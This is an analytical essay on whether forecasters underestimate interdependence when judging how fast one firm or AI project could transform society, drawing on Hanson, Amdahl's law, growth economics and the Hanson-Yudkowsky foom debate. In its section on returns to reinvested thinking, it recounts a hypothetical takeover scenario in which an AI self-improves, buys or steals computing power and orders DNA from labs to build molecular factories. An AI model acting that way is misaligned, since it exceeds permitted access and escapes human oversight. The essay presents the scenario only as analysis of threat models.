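# How people judge how fast one actor or group can change society, and whether they underestimate interdependence

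## What is being judged, and what would count as a bias

Economists, investors, military planners and science-fiction writers all guess how fast one actor can change a society, whether that actor is a firm, a state, an inventor or a laboratory that builds artificial intelligence (AI). They might ask, for example, how soon a single company with a much better technology could change how most people live. Robin Hanson (2001), in *Dreams of Autarky*, argued that people who expect dramatic futures picture such groups as too self-sufficient. To test a claim like this, we first need to settle what a person has to estimate to answer such a question, and what would show that they had answered it badly.

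### The parts of the judgment

Suppose a company's software designs medicines far better than any human team can. A forecast of when most people will be taking those medicines needs four estimates. The first is the company's ability, meaning how good its designs are and how quickly it can produce more of them. The second is its dependence, meaning what it needs from others before it can act, such as chemical plants, trial volunteers and regulators who read the results. The third is propagation, meaning how the medicines' effects spread through doctors, insurers and rivals who copy the idea, some of whom will speed the change while others slow it. The fourth is time. Someone may know every step and still misjudge how long the steps take together, because delays add up and growth compounds.

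Dependence and propagation together make up interdependence, in which both what one part of a system can do and what its actions lead to depend on other parts. *How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?* (Grisogono, 2020) similarly describes many causal pathways "leading to, and fanning out from, any event". Feedbacks along these pathways amplify some changes and suppress others, so extrapolating in a straight line from the present can give badly wrong predictions. Grisogono adds that people habitually look for "the cause" of an event, or "the person" responsible for it. That habit can inflate estimates of the company's own ability, because an observer who gives the company sole credit for a new medicine overlooks the plants and the patients.

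Ignoring interdependence can make a forecast of change too high or too low. Someone who forgets that the company needs trials and factories will expect the new medicines too soon, while someone who forgets that rivals will copy them, and that other firms will build on the copies, may expect too little change. (If the people affected later mostly resist, forgetting them makes the forecast too high instead.) A person who forgets everything outside the company may arrive at roughly the right date because the errors cancel. It is therefore hard to tell from the date alone whether the forecaster understood interdependence, and the studies in the following sections have to be sorted by whether they test neglect of what an actor needs or neglect of knock-on effects. An experiment in which people overlook knock-on effects gives no direct support to the idea that they overlook what an actor needs.

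In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back a process however well the other tasks go. A desktop computer now gives each user about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but users are not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which calculation is worth running. Weak links delay the gains from AI, but Jones thinks they may make the dangers arrive sooner, because damage to one link can severely harm the whole process. For example, a bad actor could use a powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. On this view, a small group could wreck part of the existing economy even if it depends far too much on others to build a new one quickly.

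### The bottleneck formula

For one kind of dependence there is exact arithmetic. Let a job take one unit of time, and let a new technology make a share p of the work s times faster. The untouched work still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated work now takes p/s. The whole job therefore becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that bringing a medicine to patients takes ten years, of which eight are work that the company's software can speed up and two are clinical trials. Then p is 0.8. Software that works ten times faster cuts the eight years to 0.8, the total falls to 2.8 years, and the whole becomes about 3.6 times faster. At a hundred times faster the gain is 4.8. With software of unlimited speed the two years of trials remain, and the gain stops at 5.

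Increasing the software's speed from tenfold to unlimited saves less than ten months. Shortening the trials from two years to one, with the software still at tenfold, would cut the total to 1.8 years and raise the gain to about 5.6, which is more than infinitely fast software would achieve with two-year trials. A bottleneck here is a step that limits the speed of the whole however fast the other steps become. Most of the disagreement about a company like this one is about what its bottlenecks are and whether anybody can remove them.

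Engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law, although the paper behind it has no equations. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against computers with many processors working in parallel. He reported that "housekeeping", the shuffling of data around a calculation, had taken up about 40 percent of executed instructions for roughly a decade and seemed to have to be done in sequence. He thought a specialised system might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Overhead alone would then limit the speedup to five to seven times. But he also admitted that engineers had got past every earlier bottleneck, and that it had always been difficult to foresee how.

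The formula holds only if nobody replaces or reorganises the remaining steps or changes the size of the job. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) describes an early case in which the size changed. Three programs at Sandia National Laboratories were 0.4 to 0.8 percent sequential, so the formula allows them a speedup of roughly 110 to 200 on a machine with 1,024 processors. Gustafson's group measured 1,016 to 1,021. The formula's arithmetic was sound, but users who get a bigger machine run a larger problem on it, with a finer grid. The sequential part hardly grows, so its share of the work shrinks. A company with much better software might likewise attempt different medicines instead of developing the old ones faster. But Gustafson's result doesn't help with a job of fixed size, such as developing the one drug a patient is waiting for.

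For a whole economy the ceiling depends on how easily one kind of output can stand in for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ; the lower it is, the more each task needs the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share p of total costs, with everything else unchanged. Output rises by a factor of

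(1 / (1 − p))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

At σ = 1/2 this is 1/(1 − p), the same ceiling as in the bottleneck formula. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, so unlimited automation of it adds about 2 percent to output at σ = 1/2, and less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They estimate that roughly a third of the economy is work a person could do remotely at a computer. Unlimited automation of that third raises output by less than 20 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 50 percent at σ = 1/2. At σ = 3/4 output more than triples, and at σ = 1 there is no ceiling, because no task is essential. A disagreement about σ that looks small can therefore change a forecast from mild improvement to upheaval.

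Some critics reject the picture of a single chain. *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong by a writer with a background in manufacturing engineering, proposes that a self-contained cluster of automated mines and factories could grow without waiting for the rest of the economy, so steel output could grow tenfold without hospitals and law firms doing the same. One commenter replied that almost everything lies within a few steps of concrete, steel or copper wire, so an independent cluster would have to match the economy of a large country. The author partly conceded the point, answering that the ceiling on growth would hold until the cluster could make most of its own inputs. How small such a cluster could be is an empirical question, and neither of them measured it.

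### When a wrong answer is a bias

To call a judgment biased, one has to compare it with the correct answer or the best one available. In much of psychology this is easy. In a memory test, for example, the experimenter knows which words were on the list. *Rationality and the illusion of choice* contrasts such tasks with research on reasoning and decisions, where experimenters need a theory from outside psychology before they can call any answer an error. The bottleneck formula can serve as that theory when an experimenter fixes the steps of a job and asks how much time a faster machine would save, but not in the case of the company and its medicines, where people disagree about whether the steps are fixed.

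Statisticians define the bias of an estimate as the difference between its average value and the true value. Hahn and Harris (2014) start from that definition in *What Does It Mean to be Biased* and set three requirements for saying that people have a bias that damages their beliefs. The judgments must be wrong on average, they must be wrong across a broad range of cases, and the error must do harm, starting with reduced accuracy. They think most research on bias fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

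Researchers need to test a broad range of cases before they can identify a bias. Hahn and Harris give the example of people who pay too little attention to how common a disease is. These people trust a positive test too much when the disease is rare and too little when it is common. A researcher who studied only rare diseases would conclude that people are overconfident, and one who studied only common diseases would conclude the opposite. Both would miss that people use the right information but give it too little weight. Studies of lone companies can go wrong in the same way. If people guess a middling speed for every new technology, they will seem credulous in a study of slow-spreading inventions and blind to change in a study of fast-spreading ones. *Moral judgment as information processing* similarly criticizes psychologists for calling both a pattern and its opposite a bias. For example,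 people who rate themselves above others show "self-enhancement", and people who rate themselves below others show "self-effacement". Researchers can keep adding to such a list indefinitely if they have no standard for what an accurate judgment would be.

Bias also differs from inaccuracy. An estimate's average squared error is the square of its bias plus its variance, which measures how widely estimates scatter around their own average. Always leaning towards slow change may therefore make a forecaster more accurate, over many forecasts, than an unbiased one whose guesses vary widely. Hahn and Harris also point out that a person who would lose far more by missing an event than by raising a false alarm should raise the alarm on weaker evidence. Someone who warns that one company might take over the world could be doing this, so the warning does not prove that their estimate is inflated.

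Hahn and Harris use the psychologist David Funder's distinction between an error, which is a departure from a model of correct judgment in an experiment, and a mistake, which is a wrong judgment about something in the real world. A habit that produces errors on an artificial problem may serve people well elsewhere. For example, participants who ignore side effects in a ten-minute puzzle might be applying a rule that works in ordinary life, where many side effects are small. The puzzle doesn't show whether that rule also works for a technology that could change how most people live.

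When people judge the future, the true value doesn't exist yet. Hahn and Harris advise examining how people get from evidence to belief in such cases, because even the best available inference will sometimes be wrong. In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly treats a bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that this is too broad. People who once believed that the sun circles the earth were systematically wrong, but they had fitted their belief to the evidence they had, so the reviewer would call that a mistake rather than a bias.

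The current dispute over AI and economic growth seems to reflect different theories more than a bias on either side. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if automation continues as it has in American business generally, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would be under steady growth. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer sector has, incomes in the model become infinite at around the same date. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), by a blogger who had heard Jones speak, predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario Jones considers. It attributes the gap to different assumptions about when automation will arrive and how much constraints will limit it. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise attributes most of the disagreement to how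 seriously economists take bottlenecks.

None of these models can be the standard for judging the others. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated, a step they call "heroic". Their central estimate is that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1. A reader who rejects their forecast because of this uncertainty has a reason, and could be called biased only if they also erred in the same direction on questions with known answers. A bias may have made a theory attractive to someone, but we can't tell that from forecasts alone.

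Several kinds of evidence are relevant, and they differ mostly in how good a standard they provide for checking people's judgments. Written arguments by Hanson and his opponents lay out what each side assumes, but not how common an error is. Laboratory experiments, including some on whether people understand bottlenecks, can measure the size and direction of errors against a known answer, but in problems much smaller than a society. Surveys can compare what people believe they know or could do unaided with what they manage when tested. Historical data on leaders, inventors and small groups can provide an estimate of how much difference they actually made. Panels of forecasters can show which assumptions divide informed people about AI, but not who is right until the forecast dates arrive. The record of AI in 2025 and 2026 allows a comparison of some expectations with events, but only for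 one technology over two years.

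## The argument that futurists imagine groups as too self-sufficient

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, posted the first version of "Dreams of Autarky" to an email discussion list in September 1999. Autarky means self-sufficiency. Hanson had noticed that many visions of the future involve an unusual amount of self-sufficiency, and he wondered whether people had failed to adjust to how much they now depend on each other. Two years later, he claimed more confidently that people who, like him, expect very large changes have a common bias. They "tend to expect an unrealistic degree of autarky, or independence".

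### The premises

The argument starts with biology. A cell makes most of what it needs, and a human body needs little beyond air, water, food and some warmth. Human minds evolved to work with only minor inputs from other minds. Members of a tribe of a few tens of people divided up the work and so came to depend on each other, but until a few centuries ago most humans lived in tribes that could get by on their own.

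Trade then led towns, and later whole regions, to specialize. A shop now sells goods from far away, made of parts from other distant places. Hanson thinks the gains from specialization far exceed the seemingly extravagant cost of moving all this around, and have made the modern world rich. Human minds took shape before any of this, so most people have not come to terms with it. His evidence is that people readily support limits on international trade without realizing how much of their wealth comes from it. He infers that futurists, perhaps unconsciously, picture the company or colony of the future as a small tribe.

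The evidence about trade only weakly supports that last step. People may want trade barriers because they fear for their jobs or distrust a foreign supplier, even if they know the barriers cost money. In the 1999 version, Hanson even mentions that tribes "had much to fear from strong dependence on neighboring tribes". Someone with that fear would want self-sufficiency even without overestimating how well it works.

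Hanson also makes an economic argument. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade, and the traders stay far ahead. Self-sufficient factories and colonies may therefore be physically possible, but people will rarely choose to build them. If he is right, forecasts full of them are mistaken even if the explanation about tribal minds is wrong.

### Six cases, 25 years later

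Hanson's first case is space colonies. Europeans who settled the Americas could largely feed themselves with farming methods that suited the climate, and came in large numbers only once the crossing cost about as much as a move within Europe. Sending material to orbit costs far more than moving it around on Earth, so a space colony could import only a tiny fraction of its supplies and would have to make the rest. Hanson pointed out that self-sufficient colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier, and that hardly anyone wants to build those. He expected nearby space to stay empty until people could send up a lot of mass cheaply.

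SpaceX is developing its Starship rocket to do that. Starship has reached orbit, but Andrew Jones (2026) reports in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that it still has to demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars. SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, had planned to send five uncrewed ships to Mars in 2026 and people in 2028. By February 2026, he put the first Mars flights five to seven years away, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*. He wanted to build a "self-growing city" on the Moon first and thought this was possible in under ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026).

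The delays fit Hanson's forecast, but they may not come from the bias he described. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes plans that assume dependence on Earth. SpaceX wants lunar factories to make satellites from local raw materials and chips shipped from Earth. NASA intends to set up power, cargo transport and communications between 2029 and 2032, before it makes its outpost livable, and has picked eight companies to compete for up to $10 billion in delivery contracts. Musk was too optimistic about Mars, but planners can also miss their dates when they account for every delivery from Earth. They may instead disagree with Hanson about costs. In *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (2000) told a correspondent that space offers volume, matter and energy, which Earth has plenty of for now, whereas SpaceX tells investors that lunar materials could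 ease shortages on Earth.

Hanson's second case is what he calls "genie nanotech". The engineer Eric Drexler first described tiny self-copying machines that could live off their surroundings like bacteria, and later favored factories the size of a refrigerator. Such a factory would use a design file and a few standard chemicals to make ordinary consumer goods and more factories. Hanson put manufacturing at about 15 percent of economic output, and manufacturing equipment at about 5 percent. Control over individual atoms could directly make only the equipment cheap. By the bottleneck formula, free equipment would raise output by about 5 percent, and free manufacturing would raise it by about 18 percent. To get the larger gain, engineers would also have to automate everything that people do in and around factories, including quality control, waste management and recovery from errors.

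Nobody has built anything close to this. An AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory arranged 37 molecules into a honeycomb on a copper surface. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that this took 25 hours and about 900 attempts, and that a person occasionally had to repair the microscope's tip. Other researchers have used molecular tools to bond carbon fragments at chosen sites, though Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* says these experiments do not amount to a molecular assembler. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), a paper from this field, credits more than forty contributors and acknowledges funding from the Canadian government and a banknote company.

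A machine that took many people to invent might still need few suppliers once it was running, so the long list of contributors doesn't show whether Hanson is right about the finished factory. It is also unclear how many experts ever expected the genie version. Drexler told the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that his proposal doesn't include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. This addresses objections to the range of products, but Hanson objected to the idea that the factory would have few links to the rest of the economy.

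Hanson did much worse on artificial intelligence. He was writing about software that could pass the Turing test by convincing someone talking to it from a distance that it was human. He observed that companies in 2001 stored knowledge in software and in human workers. Software was cheap to copy but worked only in the setting it was built for. Workers cost more but could adapt, because each had broad common sense. Software with both strengths would have to depend much less on its setting than any existing program did. Hanson thought this was unlikely "anytime soon" unless engineers learned to copy human brains into machines. He suggested that software might become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone made a single module that could pass the test.

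The order turned out to be the reverse, as language models that can each converse on almost any subject, draft a contract and write a program arrived while most other software was still narrow. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems in 2026 completing very large software engineering jobs when the results are easy to check. In 2019, Hanson had told the research group AI Impacts that if progress doesn't come in large jumps and nobody knows how much research remains, there is good reason to think human-level AI is not, for example, five years away (summarized in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*).

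Hanson used "independence" both for a program that works in many settings and for a company that needs few suppliers, and this failure counts more against his argument about the first. Language models depend much less on their setting than the programs of 2001 did, a change Hanson had doubted. But their makers achieved this by training them on text that millions of other people had written, using chips from specialized factories, so a program can work in many settings even when its maker relies heavily on others.

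Hanson's fourth case is the "local singularity", now more often called a local takeoff or "foom". One small group, perhaps a company or a small country, makes a sudden advance that helps it make further advances, until it outgrows everyone else. Hanson argued that this idea assumes that progress in the key technology depends only on advances the group can keep producing by itself, and that the technology alone is enough to take over the world. He wrote in 2001 that no technology had yet fitted this description. No group has taken over the world since, but that is weak evidence about whether a later AI project could.

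Hanson doubts that one group could pull away from the rest, but he accepts that the world as a whole could change very fast. In the essay he noted that the world economy had doubled about every fifteen years over the previous century, compared with every thousand years before the industrial revolution and every two hundred thousand before farming. In a later passage, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expects that if past trends continue, a transition lasting roughly a decade will occur within the next few centuries, after which the economy may double every few months.

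The last two cases are about privacy and law. With digital credentials, people could use cryptography to keep a separate identity for each relationship. For example, an applicant could prove to an employer that she went to a good school without revealing anything else about her past. Hanson replied that employers would ask for more, and that small leaks would let others connect the identities. His correspondent Chris Hibbert blamed the US government for linking people's records through a common identification number, but Hanson said he wouldn't be optimistic even without the government's involvement. Many people now use pseudonyms online, but employers and banks still generally want a legal name.

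Under private law, each person would subscribe to a legal service, and the services would agree by treaty on which rules apply when their customers meet. Criminal law and accident law affect how carefully people treat those around them, so everyone would need to know which law covered each stranger they passed. Some proposals have people wear pins to show this. People would also care about treaties between other services, and if everyone gets a say in those, the law is no longer private. Businesses can choose an arbitrator, as they could in 2001, but states have not let pairs of residents write their own criminal law.

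Hanson's doubts have therefore proved right so far in five cases out of six. This supports his argument less than it seems to, because someone who assumed that every radical idea on the list would fail would have got the same five right without considering interdependence. Only some of the failures involve too much dependence on others. Other people's demands held back digital credentials, as Hanson expected, but the nanofactory hasn't yet got far enough for a lack of suppliers to matter.

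### Where the bias might come from

In 2021 the writer Magnus Vinding proposed two further reasons why people might expect one AI project to take over. The first, in *Two biases relevant to expected AI scenarios*, draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argues that humans evolved in egalitarian groups whose members joined forces against anyone who tried to dominate them. People may therefore have evolved to be especially alert to upstarts, and an AI that grows in secret and seizes control closely resembles one.

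The second comes from Joseph Henrich's book *The WEIRDest People in the World*. Henrich argues that people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies explain events by the traits of individuals and so believe in a "myth of the heroic inventor". In his account, inventions usually come from lucky recombinations of existing ideas, several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, and each person adds a little to a much longer process. Vinding suggests that Westerners who apply this myth to AI will expect one project to gain power through its own innovations.

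Hanson (1999) touched on the fear of upstarts in *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, a reply posted eight days after the essay. He called military coups an "ancient fear" and argued that one small group was unlikely to take over the world by force, partly because people are quick to notice and stop coups. This vigilance could lead people to expect takeovers too often while also making takeovers rarer. Hanson added that believers in a local singularity think technology removes this protection, because few people would be watching for a sudden technical advance or able to stop it.

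Two readers of the essay offered simpler explanations. David Blenkinsop wrote that it is easier to think about a complicated world by ignoring most of its connections and concentrating on the local problem. He noticed that Hanson did this too, by calling organisms autonomous when they depend on an ecosystem. Hanson answered that he meant relatively autonomous. Hibbert's explanation was that many otherwise farsighted people are unfamiliar with economics. Hanson later said something similar about hard takeoff, in which an AI becomes vastly more capable within days or weeks. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he thought that immersion in computer science makes such scenarios seem likely, while immersion in economics makes them seem unlikely.

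None of these writers spelled out how to tell the explanations apart, but the explanations predict different errors. If Hanson is right about tribal minds, people everywhere should underestimate what a small group needs from outside, whether the group is curing diseases or planning a coup. They should make this mistake less often about one person, since members of a tribe always depended on each other. If Henrich is right about individualism, people should exaggerate the lone inventor's credit most, and they should do so more in the United States than in, say, Japan. Cross-cultural experiments on how people explain events are relevant here, although most of them concern past events.

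The vigilance Boehm describes should matter mainly for threats. Suppose researchers describe the same company to two sets of people, telling one that it wants to end malaria and the other that it wants to control the government. If people have this vigilance, the second set should expect the company to gain power faster. They might still understand that it needs allies and suppliers, because upstarts in a tribe needed allies too. Vigilance could therefore exaggerate people's fears of a takeover without making them overlook how much the company depends on others.

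If Blenkinsop is right, people should overlook a group's imitators as readily as its suppliers, and so make errors in both directions. These errors should shrink when a question lists the overlooked connections. If Hibbert's explanation is right, economists should do better than engineers. To test this, researchers would need questions with known answers, because a difference between the two professions' forecasts wouldn't show which were more accurate.

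### How strong the argument is

Hanson inferred a bias from examples that he chose himself. In 1999 he began with a theme he had noticed in "many dreams of the future", and he didn't count the visions that lacked it. Many people have predicted global computer networks, world government or ever closer trade, all of which involve more interdependence. Hanson's list also changed between versions. He added digital credentials after the September 1999 post, and a wish for academics with broader interests, which had its own entry in that post, was only a remark in the conclusion by 2001. Testing whether futurists tend to imagine groups as too self-sufficient would mean collecting forecasts regardless of their content and comparing them with what happened. Hahn and Harris require this broad range of cases before they will call an error a bias.

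Even if published forecasts lean towards self-sufficiency, that might reflect what people like to read. Hanson admits that interdependence "doesn't seem romantic" and so rarely features in science fiction. Novelists and publishers may prefer isolated colonies and lone geniuses because they make better stories. Published visions would then be full of self-sufficient groups even if most people who think about the future judge interdependence well.

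Explaining where a belief comes from does not show that it is false. Vinding writes that it would be a mistake to dismiss foom because of the two biases, and he treats them as a reason to be "somewhat more skeptical" and to re-examine the belief. How much more skeptical depends on what the belief rested on. Suppose instinct would lead 60 percent of people to expect a takeover whether or not one was coming. The popularity of the expectation would then not be evidence for it, and anyone who had relied on that popularity should go back to whatever the other evidence supports. An engineer with a specific argument about self-improving software would have no reason to become more skeptical, because the argument would be as strong or weak as before.

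A group that depends on others might still pull ahead of them. When Hanson reposted parts of the essay in 2008, during his debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a reader objected that isolated groups were the wrong thing to worry about. The reader's example was Google, which uses ideas and goods from the rest of the world but keeps some of the tools it builds to itself. In *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky*, a later discussion on LessWrong, a commenter raised the related worry that an AI could speed up the work around it by making copies of itself instead of waiting for humans. The copies might depend heavily on each other but hardly at all on people.

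Hanson answered part of this in the 2016 conversation. He argued that other groups have usually been able to copy an innovation or trade with the innovator, and that hard takeoff requires an AI that doesn't need to trade or cooperate in any domain. The Google example challenges the first claim, since a company can buy what it needs while keeping rivals from copying its tools. When Hibbert wrote in 2000 that people are interdependent in discovery as well as in production, Hanson agreed but said the case for discovery "isn't quite as strong".

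### The opposite hypothesis

People may instead expect tomorrow to look like today, and so underestimate what a small group can do. Hanson opens his essay with some support for this view. He says that many, and probably most, smart and knowledgeable people expect only modest change over the next century or doubt that anyone can foresee more. He suggests that this might be wishful thinking, since expecting little change excuses people from thinking about it, or that they might find it hard to believe that minds are mechanical and so overlook what machines could do. He then warns other futurists not to settle for these explanations, because critics can explain futurists' beliefs by wishful thinking too.

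Events in AI since then favor the opposite hypothesis more than Hanson's. He was correcting for overexcitement, and he was too pessimistic about the technology that has mattered most. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected rapid progress, wrote a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like" and later told Asterisk, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that his method had worked better than he expected. But he is one forecaster judging his own work, and people who remember him may have forgotten others who expected equally rapid progress and were wrong.

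Interdependence can itself lead people to underestimate small groups. A firm with thirty employees can rent computers, hire a factory in another country and sell to customers on every continent. An observer who assumes the firm must do all this by itself will underestimate it. Interdependence may also decline, which would surprise people who have learned to expect it. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* predicts that advanced AI will gradually reduce how much humans need each other, and says that audiences often fail to grasp how much the technology will change.

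Both hypotheses could be true of different people. Hanson's claim covers only those who already expect dramatic change, so most of the public could underestimate change while futurists credit too much of it to one group. A study could distinguish the hypotheses by asking people when a single company will achieve a particular advance and when a whole industry will. People who expect the future to resemble the present should give dates that are too late for both. Hanson's futurists should err mainly by giving dates that are too early for the single company.

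### The missing direct test

No study appears to have tested whether what people are told about a group's dependence on others affects how fast they think it could change or take over a society. The closest thing is an informal 2023 poll in which Hanson asked his 77,000 Twitter followers what they feared most about AI. He reported that most respondents chose the option he identified with foom over more ordinary worries, such as inequality or propaganda. A commenter on *Linkpost*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay in which Hanson reported the result, objected that the popular answer also covered scenarios in which AI improves slowly and no single project races ahead.

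Even without that ambiguity, the poll couldn't show whether people neglect dependence. Followers of an economist who has argued about foom for years are an unusual sample. Hanson asked them what they feared, which needn't be what they thought likely, and he didn't ask how long a takeover would take or what the AI would need from others. Researchers could test the idea more directly by describing a company to three groups of people. They would tell the first group that the company makes its own chips and electricity, the second that it buys them from dozens of suppliers, and the third nothing about suppliers. If the third group's forecasts matched the first group's, that would be evidence that people assume a company is self-sufficient when nobody mentions dependence.

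## Arguments over whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog for several weeks about local takeoff, which Yudkowsky thought a single AI might cause by improving itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts. Economists have since expressed much of the disagreement in equations, which make it easier to see what each side thinks a leading group needs from other people.

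### UberTool and the inventor of the mouse

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools can be used to improve each other, as when better chips run better software for designing chips. UberTool has found an unusually good set of such tools. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself and repeat the cycle until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. He thought bursts of mutual improvement usually ran out quickly, and he counted only three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

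The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later, the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights that build up among a large community of makers and users. In 2000, Hanson had admitted that the case for interdependence was weaker for discovery than for production. Engelbart's story strengthens that case, but it is only one example, and because the money ran out, we can't tell how much the team might have achieved with its tools.

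Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools didn't improve the part of the work that mattered. Cutting and pasting makes typing easier but leaves the hard thinking to the writer's brain. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of writing is struggling with the typewriter, the 20 percent improvement he expected would really be 2 percent. Relying on outsiders' progress shrinks the gain further. If a company makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 percent better at making it speeds up the company's overall progress by half a percent.

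Yudkowsky compared tools such as Engelbart's mouse to an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If the compiler makes itself 20 percent faster and uses the time saved to find a few more improvements, the next version might be 24 percent faster than the original and the one after that 24.8 percent, but the total would never pass 25 percent. Yudkowsky thought an AI that improved its own thinking might escape this limit, because each gain would make it better at finding the next. To illustrate the difference, he asked readers to imagine that every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

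A program that can modify itself may still stop improving, as Yudkowsky's own example shows. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that could change its own rules of thumb, including its rules for changing rules. It became champion of a war game but then stopped finding improvements, which Yudkowsky attributed to a lack of insight. The dispute is therefore about how much each improvement helps produce the next.

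Yudkowsky, a prominent believer in local takeoff, did consider how much a group depends on others. He noted that Engelbart had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, and that a firm can't speed up work that others do for it. He concluded that a group could pull far ahead only if it took over most of the work behind its own progress. Hanson listed conditions that keep one competitor from winning by too much, such as firms needing each other's inputs, leaks of information and shared standards. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added to it. He could still have underestimated dependence, since someone can name every supplier and misjudge how hard each would be to replace.

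### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the question as one about returns on investment, meaning how much better at thinking an AI becomes when it spends its thinking on improving itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

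In the Chicago reactor, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before (k = 1.0006), and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because a few neutrons were released late, by fission fragments that took time to decay. With the same k and no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of an AI's growth likewise depends on both how much each round of improvement adds and how long it takes.

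Yudkowsky described three possible futures. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, and problems get harder so quickly that millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one would. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AIs gradually join an economy of billions of people, and each contributes only a tiny fraction of progress, though world output may eventually double every few months. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds are short. An AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals more computing power. It then emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which advertise delivery within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to start building molecular factories.

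Even this last AI depends on others at first. It moves quickly because other people have already built laboratories that will take its orders. The laboratories could refuse, but none do in the scenario. A reader who finds the story convincing may have forgotten that suppliers can refuse, or may have concluded that they wouldn't notice in time to do so.

Yudkowsky didn't claim to know k. Fermi could calculate which layer of uranium would start the reaction because he understood neutrons, but nobody understood thinking as well as Fermi understood neutrons. Yudkowsky wanted people on every side to write down their assumed returns precisely enough that past events could contradict them.

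### The research-feedback model

Several recent papers do something close to this, using an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe economic growth. Let A be the level of technology, which here means how much useful work AI software gets out of each unit of computing power. Let R be research effort. Leaving out a constant,

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1. It is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If human researchers do all the work and their number stays the same, growth slows as A rises.

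Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains what changes when AI does the research. Suppose the number of computers is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many artificial researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate of A = A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ − β).

As the technology improves, its growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1, slows down if λ/β is below 1, and stays at a constant percentage rate if λ/β is exactly 1.

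Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might change the world, works through an example of each kind in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It starts with one artificial researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the next eighteen. There is no duplication, so λ is 1, and tripling the papers needed for each doubling corresponds to a β of about 1.58. λ/β is therefore about 0.63, and progress fizzles.

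If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first doubling again takes two months, but the second takes one and a half and the third just over one. Here β is about 0.58 and λ/β is about 1.7. The doublings keep getting shorter, so infinitely many would fit into eight months. Forethought expects physical limits to end the process before then, but it doesn't know how far software could improve first.

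Software progress can be fast even if it fizzles. If the ratio is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. So someone can expect one company to change a great deal in a year without believing in an explosion.

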